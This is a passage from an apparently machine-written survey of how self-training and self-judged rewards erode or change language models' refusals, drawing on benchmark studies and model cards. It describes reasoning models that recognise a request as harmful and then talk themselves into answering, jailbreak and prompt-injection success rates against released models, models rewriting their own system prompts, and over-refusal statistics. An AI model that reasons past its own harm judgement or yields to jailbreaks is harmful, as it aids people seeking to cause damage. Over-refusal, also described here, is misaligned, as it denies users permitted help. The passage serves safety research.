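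The last row of the table comes from an automatic search for the sequence of steps that solved the most coding problems. The winning sequence had the model write three answers and choose one. If each answer were independently a refusal 36.3% of the time, and the model always chose an answer that complied when there was one, it would refuse only when all three answers were refusals, which would happen 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time. The observed rate was 5.6%. Answers to the same prompt aren't independent, so the close match is partly luck. But choosing the most complete of several answers can remove most refusals even if the model's tendency to refuse hasn't changed. A self-rewarding loop whose rubric favors useful answers selects answers in a similar way, then trains the model on them.

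*SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had adapted through earlier tasks with versions that had not. Across three models, the adapted agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%) and the others had 833 (24%). The test is designed to find situations in which pressure to satisfy users leads to later failures, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

### Weak starting points and ordinary forgetting

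Absolute-Zero's starting models already gave unsafe answers to between about a fifth and nearly half of the harmful prompts. Perhaps such models easily stop refusing because they never learned to refuse reliably. If so, the decline would be weak evidence about chat models with thorough safety training.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) provide evidence against this explanation in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, for 500 steps under Absolute-Zero and, separately, under EVOL-RL, which improves mathematical reasoning. On AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly harmful requests, refusal rates fell from 96–99% to around 70–75%. This drop of roughly 25 points is much larger than the falls in safe answers on HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench, though these models also started with higher rates. It is slightly smaller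 than the two coder models' drops on RedCode-Gen, which also counts refusals.

Refusal rates fell 15–20 points in the first 200 steps and later leveled off. Using the midpoint of each reported range, we estimate that about 85% of the total shift in log-odds happened in those 200 steps. A constant push toward compliance would have produced only 40% of the shift by then, and a self-reinforcing one would have produced less. Training on unrelated skills therefore seems to weaken refusals quickly at first and then have little further effect, at least in small models.

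Ordinary forgetting is harder to rule out. A neural network trained on one task often loses skills that the task doesn't exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If this explains the lost refusals, they would fade after almost any narrow training, whether or not the model generated its own problems.

An experiment by Shao and colleagues supports this view. They looked through the problems and solutions from an Absolute-Zero run and found harmless coding tasks. They then used supervised learning to fine-tune the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the correct solutions, with no self-play or reward.

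| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Safe answers (HarmBench) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 70.5% |
| After Absolute-Zero's reinforcement learning | 63.5% |
| After fine-tuning on the same run's correct solutions | 52.25% |

Shao and colleagues suggest that optimization pressure may be the main cause. The result shows more directly that the decline doesn't require the self-play loop, since simple imitation of harmless code caused a larger decline. However, this result comes from one model, and the two methods may have changed the weights by different amounts.

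Training a self-trained model with DPO on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers raised its share of safe answers on HarmBench from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training. This recovered most of the small loss, but it required outside data, which a fully self-contained loop wouldn't have.

A better test would compare self-training with the same number of training steps on human-written problems, using the same checker. If refusals fell equally in both runs, forgetting would be enough to explain the decline.

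### Models that talk themselves into complying

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes reasoning models that notice a request is harmful and then reason their way to answering it. This differs from forgetting in the usual sense, where a model no longer produces a behavior it once learned. The models had trained on harmless mathematics, science or code, some by imitating written reasoning and others through reinforcement learning, so this is evidence about training on other skills in general rather than self-training in particular.

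In one example, a user asks for a strategy for stealing customers' credit card details from a store. The model first writes that credit card theft is a serious crime. It then writes that the user might be a security professional testing defenses, although the user never said so, and gives a plan. In other cases, the model treats the request as hypothetical or meant for a story.

Yong and Bach used the 313 harmful prompts in the StrongREJECT test. Another language model rated each final answer for harm on a scale of 1 to 5, with a cutoff of 2. Attack success was below 5% for the starting models and 60–95% for the reasoning models built from them. In 20–60% of the successful attacks, the reasoning contained at least one sentence in which the model justified complying despite its objections. Much of the increase in attack success therefore has some other cause, or one that doesn't appear in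 the written reasoning.

In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning also correctly stated that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether the prompts were safe, the reasoning models called 95–99% of them unsafe. This second result is weaker evidence than it appears because every prompt was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 100%. Still, a lost ability to recognize harm can't alone explain why a model answers a request after stating that it is illegal.

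Yong and Bach studied how the excuses affect s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning. They identified one pattern of internal activity associated with judging a request harmful and another associated with complying, then measured both before and after self-jailbreaking sentences in 102 cases. As a control, they had the model rewrite each sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. The measurements below are in arbitrary units.

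| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without the excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The reasoning up to that point was identical in both conditions, so the excuse probably caused the change. Artificially strengthening the perceived-harm pattern right after an excuse also made the model refuse more often. These experiments are evidence that the excuses affected refusals in the cases studied, but they don't explain why training on harmless problems made a model produce them. Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user", in s1.1's training data.

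The repair took only 50 examples of reasoning about safety, added to the original 1,000. After retraining from the start on the combined set, the model refused more than 95% of harmful prompts and kept its accuracy on science and mathematics. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse somewhere in the reasoning, so the model mostly learned to refuse despite the excuses. The main evaluation didn't include harmless prompts that look harmful, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a general habit of refusing.

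A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may still recognize harm well enough to judge its own answers, which would help self-judged training. Ding and colleagues used this kind of gap between recognizing harm and refusing it to train models that resisted attacks. But a judge that reasons before giving its verdict could excuse a harmful answer in the same way, and Yong and Bach's classification test doesn't rule that out.

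### Why other studies found little or no decline

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They tested models before and after training on mathematics or code, using 1,418 unsafe prompts from five sets. Averaged over models and sets, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning but rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

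Results differ between starting models, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the share of answers that HarmBench's classifier labeled harmful on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (two versions) | 62.6% | 52.6%, 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
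| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on reasoning examples (two data sets) | 9.9% | 27.5%, 50.3% |

The large improvements came from a mathematics model that answered most harmful prompts to begin with. In the other four reinforcement learning runs, the share of harmful answers rose by 0.6 to 5.8 points. The largest rise, in the 32-billion-parameter model, is too big to be sampling noise on 1,000 prompts, although that model's results on the four smaller sets barely changed. Cho and colleagues treat the overall effect as negligible, but for models with safety training it seems fairer to call it small.

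They also offer a theoretical reason to expect stable safety. In the exact solution for the penalized objective, a prompt's safe-answer rate changes by

covariance of safety and e^(success/β) ÷ average of e^(success/β)

The formula predicts no change in the safe-answer rate for a prompt if safe and unsafe answers earn the reward equally often. A mathematics checker rewards neither kind of answer to a request for a bomb recipe, so the formula predicts no change there. But the formula, like the theorem about sycophancy, treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same weights for equations and bomb recipes. The worst-case bound doesn't help much when training is strong. If half of the possible answers earn a reward and training removes the other half, the bound allows the safe-answer rate to change by 100 percentage points.

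Both Cho's team and Yong and Bach tested s1.1 models and found a large increase in harmful answers after supervised fine-tuning. They disagree about reinforcement learning, because Yong and Bach also reported high attack success for two models trained only that way. Differences in the starting models, training data, amount of training and tests could all contribute to the disagreement.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the training data can matter. OLMo 3's developers released several models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time.

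| Reinforcement learning from the OLMo 3 base model | Unsafe answers (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% |
| Mixed tasks | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General tasks | 55.7% |

The result also depends on the test. The mathematics model was slightly safer than the base model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on AILuminate, where 39.2% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 35.4% of the base model's. Each figure comes from a single released model, so the differences may be due to chance variation between training runs rather than to the data.

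OLMo 3's main models went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training before reinforcement learning. The instruct version's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning to 3.9% at release, while the reasoning version's rate fell from 8.9% to 7.6%. Preference training raised the rate in both, and reinforcement learning then lowered it. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always erode refusals, even in models that already refuse well.

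Written reasoning can raise the unsafe rate without any training. Latif and colleagues switched thinking mode on and off in four Qwen3 models without changing their weights. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers in all four by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the smallest rise could have been due to chance. A before-and-after study will include this effect if it compares a model that answers directly with one that thinks first. But the effect is far too small to explain a jump from below 5% to above 60%.

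The amount of training may explain another conflict between the studies. Khattar and colleagues found that majority-vote training on mathematics barely changed attack success, but they trained on 250 batches of eight prompts, while Liu and colleagues used 500 batches of 32. Cho's team also stopped training early.

Finally, Liu and colleagues counted refusals, while Cho's team counted harmful answers, so a model that replaces refusals with vague or useless replies would look worse in the first study and unchanged in the second. Yong and Bach's cutoff of 2 on a 5-point scale also counts mildly harmful answers that HarmBench's classifier might not flag. Testing all the models on the same prompts and reporting refusals and harm separately would show how much of the disagreement remains.

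### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, studied self-modification in which the model edits its own system prompt while its weights stay fixed. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google each began with an empty prompt. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted the change or declared itself finished. Some runs had no assigned goal, some asked the model to make itself happier, and some asked it to make itself better. Each model did three runs under each of these conditions, for a total of 54.

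The two Claude models stopped on their own in every run, while GPT-4o did so in 11% of runs. One GPT-4o run continued for 101 revisions. The values stated in the prompts, such as honesty, clarity and curiosity, recurred in all six models and persisted through the revisions, although the wording kept changing.

This is evidence about the prompts' content, as Stroganov points out, and the study didn't test whether the models' refusals changed. Its analysis of shared values also counted a value only when a prompt endorsed it, so it excluded safety stated as a rule, which is how the Claude models tended to state it. A prompt could therefore lose an instruction about refusing without changing that measure.

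The lessons in the coding agent's memory came from ordinary software problems, but adding them to the prompt was followed by a 45-point fall in refusals. A prompt can keep its statements about honesty while new text about finishing tasks makes the model more compliant. Many of Stroganov's runs were also short. Claude Opus 4.5 typically stopped after one to three revisions, which left little time for drift to build up.

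The saved prompts would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could send the same harmful and harmless requests to a model under each successive version of the prompt and plot both refusal rates. The GPT-4o run would supply about a hundred points for each rate, with the model's weights held constant.

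## Released models trained partly on their own verdicts

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, have trained released models partly on the models' own verdicts. They have described in some detail how this improves general quality, but disclosed much less about refusals.

### What the developers have disclosed

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. For general tasks, where no program can check the answer, the company followed the Constitutional AI approach and used the model's own votes as feedback. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits this method with large gains in "subjective evaluations", but its passage on self-rewarding doesn't mention refusals or list the principles behind the votes. In Anthropic's original Constitutional AI experiment, the AI verdicts covered only harmlessness, while DeepSeek describes a reward for general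 use, so the shared approach doesn't show whether DeepSeek's votes covered harm.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, the announcement of a model released in July 2025, describes a "self-judging mechanism" for tasks such as writing a research report. It works like this:

1. During supervised fine-tuning, K2 learns to judge answers from existing preference data.
2. K2 writes several answers to a prompt.
3. Acting as critic, K2 compares the answers in pairs against written rubrics and ranks them.
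4. Reinforcement learning trains K2 on these rankings.
5. Results from tasks with checkable answers keep updating the critic.

Moonshot lists safety among the qualities it wanted this method to improve. But its general rubrics cover clarity, conversational flow and an objective tone, and two other rules forbid opening with praise or explaining why the answer is good. None of these concerns harm or refusals. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of prompts, some of which may cover refusals. K2 could weigh many of the rubrics against its own priors, so a bias for or against refusing could affect the rankings even if no rubric mentioned refusals.

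The fifth step ties the critic to an outside standard, but it probably does little to improve how the critic scores refusals, because a program that checks mathematics provides no information about harm. Moonshot also warns that the rubrics may favor confident answers, since they penalize disclaimers and hedging. A careful partial answer to a borderline request often contains both, so the critic might give a higher score to a full answer or a flat refusal.

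K2's training also included safety prompts. People wrote the first versions, an attacker model turned them into jailbreaks, and a judge model decided whether each attack had worked. Moonshot's description doesn't identify the judge, which could be K2, a related model or a separate system.

DeepSeek took self-judging further in V4, released in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself uses rubrics to grade answers to tasks that are hard to check, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. The judge's standard therefore changes during training by design, although a small set of human annotations still guides it. Its description of this reward doesn't mention refusals. V4's model card (DeepSeek, 2026) gives no figures for refusals, over-refusal or jailbreaks and doesn't identify who judged answers in training.

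Another step separates V4's verdicts from the released model. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, then trained a single student to match their probabilities on answers that the student wrote. This replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for the previous version. The student minimizes a weighted sum of its divergences from these teachers, and the exact solution averages their log-odds. If refusing and complying are the only two answers, and two equally weighted teachers refuse a request 99% and 50% of the time, the best student refuses it about 91% of the time. DeepSeek intends the student to learn from whichever specialist is relevant to the task, but it isn't obvious which one that would be for a borderline request. The way DeepSeek combines the teachers could therefore change refusals even if none of the teachers' verdicts changed.

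Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's main Claude models, though Anthropic notes that some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it. The existence of a constitution doesn't establish whether a model graded its own refusals, because people, the model being trained or a separate model could apply it.

Readers also can't assume that a disclosure about one release applies to the next. DeepSeek described self-judging for both V3 and V4, but the details changed considerably. Likewise, Moonshot's account of how it trained K2 doesn't establish how it trained Kimi K3, released a year later.

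### Refusal figures across releases

Anthropic publishes detailed refusal figures for its releases. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* with those quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a later card. A dash means the two sources don't supply a comparable figure.

| Release | Harmless replies to harmful requests | Over-refusal |
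|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |

The commentary compares the over-refusal rates of the three releases directly, so Anthropic presumably used the same test for all of them. The rate fell and then rose more than fourfold, but Opus 4.5 still refused only about one harmless request in 435. Most of those refusals were on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Sonnet 4.5 belongs to a different line of Claude models from the other two, so the rates don't show how one model changed through successive rounds of training.

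The figures for harmful requests are harder to compare across models. Harmful replies fell from 2.73% to 1.24% between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which are reported in the same card. The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from a later card, which may have used different prompts. With so few harmful replies, the test also has little room to show improvement.

OpenAI's figures can move just as sharply in the other direction. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi compares three OpenAI models on what he takes to be the same test. GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 97.1%, GPT-5.4-Thinking 99.8% and GPT-5.5 96.3%. He complains that OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the test measures, so the fall is hard to interpret.

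Developers often have to replace tests, but they can keep results comparable by running the new test on older models too. Anthropic introduced a test set of multi-turn election conversations alongside Claude Opus 5 and also ran it on Opus 4.8. Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses. One comparison can't show a trend, but testing later models on the same set could reveal one.

Refusals of harmful and harmless requests sometimes rise together. Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, its coding tool, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A judge that favored refusals, a stricter cybersecurity policy, or more training examples of attacks could cause this.

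### Outside tests of the same developers

When the outside research group FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test*, the model blocked every direct harmful request, but jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every subject tested, including weapons and cyberattacks. One of them was a public jailbreak made for the model's predecessor, and it worked without changes. Against that attack, at least, V4-Pro was effectively no safer than the older model, although DeepSeek had changed both its self-judging method and the final stage of training.

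Earlier DeepSeek models had the same weakness. NIST, the US standards agency, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. That gap may overstate the difference between the models themselves. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines. The US group included closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, and any filters in those services would have counted toward their results.

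The two developers known to have used self-judging have different safety records. In Moonshot's tests at the release of K2, the model passed 58% of prompts about crimes under an attack that repeatedly refines its wording, compared with 21% for a version of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 did better under prompt injection, which hides instructions in the input, passing 92% compared with K2's 76%. Moonshot used only three to six prompts for each type of crime and attack, so smaller gaps would mean little.

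A later comparison also favored Moonshot. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old jailbreak that tells a model to ignore its safety training, worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Kimi K2.6. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped develop exploits without objecting when the British and US government institutes tested it on cyberattacks. These tests used different attacks and subjects, so they don't show that Moonshot's models became less safe between K2.6 and K3.

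Models with rates near 0% or 100% can also differ greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. A similar measure could detect drift in models that refuse nearly every plain request, but it can't show why one model is harder to jailbreak than another.

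### Why the records can't isolate self-judging

Released systems often have filters around the model, so a refusal that users see may come from a filter instead. Anthropic expects the cybersecurity classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 to block some harmless requests. It adjusted them to make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still triggered more often than Opus 5's. Comparing how these three products handle harmless cybersecurity requests would therefore reflect differences in the classifiers as well as the models. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3, similarly warns that some of its refusal figures partly measure the provider's behavior.

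A filter can even make over-refusal appear to fall while the model itself gets worse. Suppose the model and the filter make independent mistakes at these invented rates:

| Release | Model refuses harmless requests | Filter blocks harmless requests | Users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.70% |
| Second | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.50% |

The model's over-refusal doubled, but users saw fewer refusals. An outside tester who had access only to the product would report an improvement.

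System prompts cause the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, another system card, reports some worse responses to conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed these by updating the system prompt on its consumer site and planned to address them in training for later models. Fable 5.1's system prompt increased harmless replies by nearly twice the reported gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. Testing without a system prompt removes this problem, but it measures a version that most consumers never use.

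Even with the filters and prompts removed, releases can still differ because of any change in training. Between releases, a developer may start from a new base model, collect new human labels, write new safety examples and change its policy on which requests to refuse. A policy change can also move a request from the harmless set to the harmful one, so the same refusal counts as an error in one release and a success in the next. If self-judging starts or expands at the same time, its effect is hard to separate from the others because each release provides only one new set of rates.

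Comparing developers doesn't solve the problem, because DeepSeek and Moonshot differ in nearly everything else too. A model also isn't a suitable control just because its developer hasn't disclosed self-judging, since the developer may have used it without saying so.

### What a developer would have to publish

The effect of self-judging would be visible if a developer published the following for one model:

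1. **The role of the verdicts.** This includes which prompts the model judged, what the rubrics said about harm and refusals, and how much of the reward came from people or other judges.
2. **Tests on both sides of the self-judged stage.** The weights from just before and just after that stage should answer the same harmful, harmless and jailbreak prompts, with no filters and the same system prompt.
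3. **A matching run with an outside judge.** Only the source of the verdicts should differ, and each version needs several runs.
4. **The judge's verdicts on a fixed set of answers.** The set should include both refusals and full answers, graded at the start and end of the stage.

The second item would show how much refusals changed during that stage, but only the third could show whether self-judging caused the change. DeepSeek-V4's developer would also need to repeat the tests after combining the specialists, since that step could reverse an earlier change or add a new one.

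The number of prompts also matters when errors are this rare. At over-refusal rates of 0.05% and 0.23%, a test of 1,000 harmless prompts would produce 0.5 and 2.3 refusals on average, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 prompts, the averages would be 5 and 23, a gap that chance would rarely produce. A smaller set of harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones would produce more refusals, but it would measure over-refusal only on difficult cases.

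*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a model family unrelated to Kimi K2, shows that running the same large test on several developers' models is practical. Its evaluation includes 88 safety tasks and 16,458 scored answers per model, all graded by GPT-5.6 Terra. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went through the same evaluation. Testing earlier Kimi and DeepSeek models the same way, with the same version of the judge, would produce scores that can be compared across each developer's models.

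Outside researchers could do much of the remaining work if developers released the weights from before the self-judged stage. Public checkpoints from OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 let researchers trace sycophancy through training, and the same approach would work for refusals. DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish the weights of finished models, so one extra checkpoint would let others measure what changed. The matching run with an outside judge would still require the developer's data and computing power.
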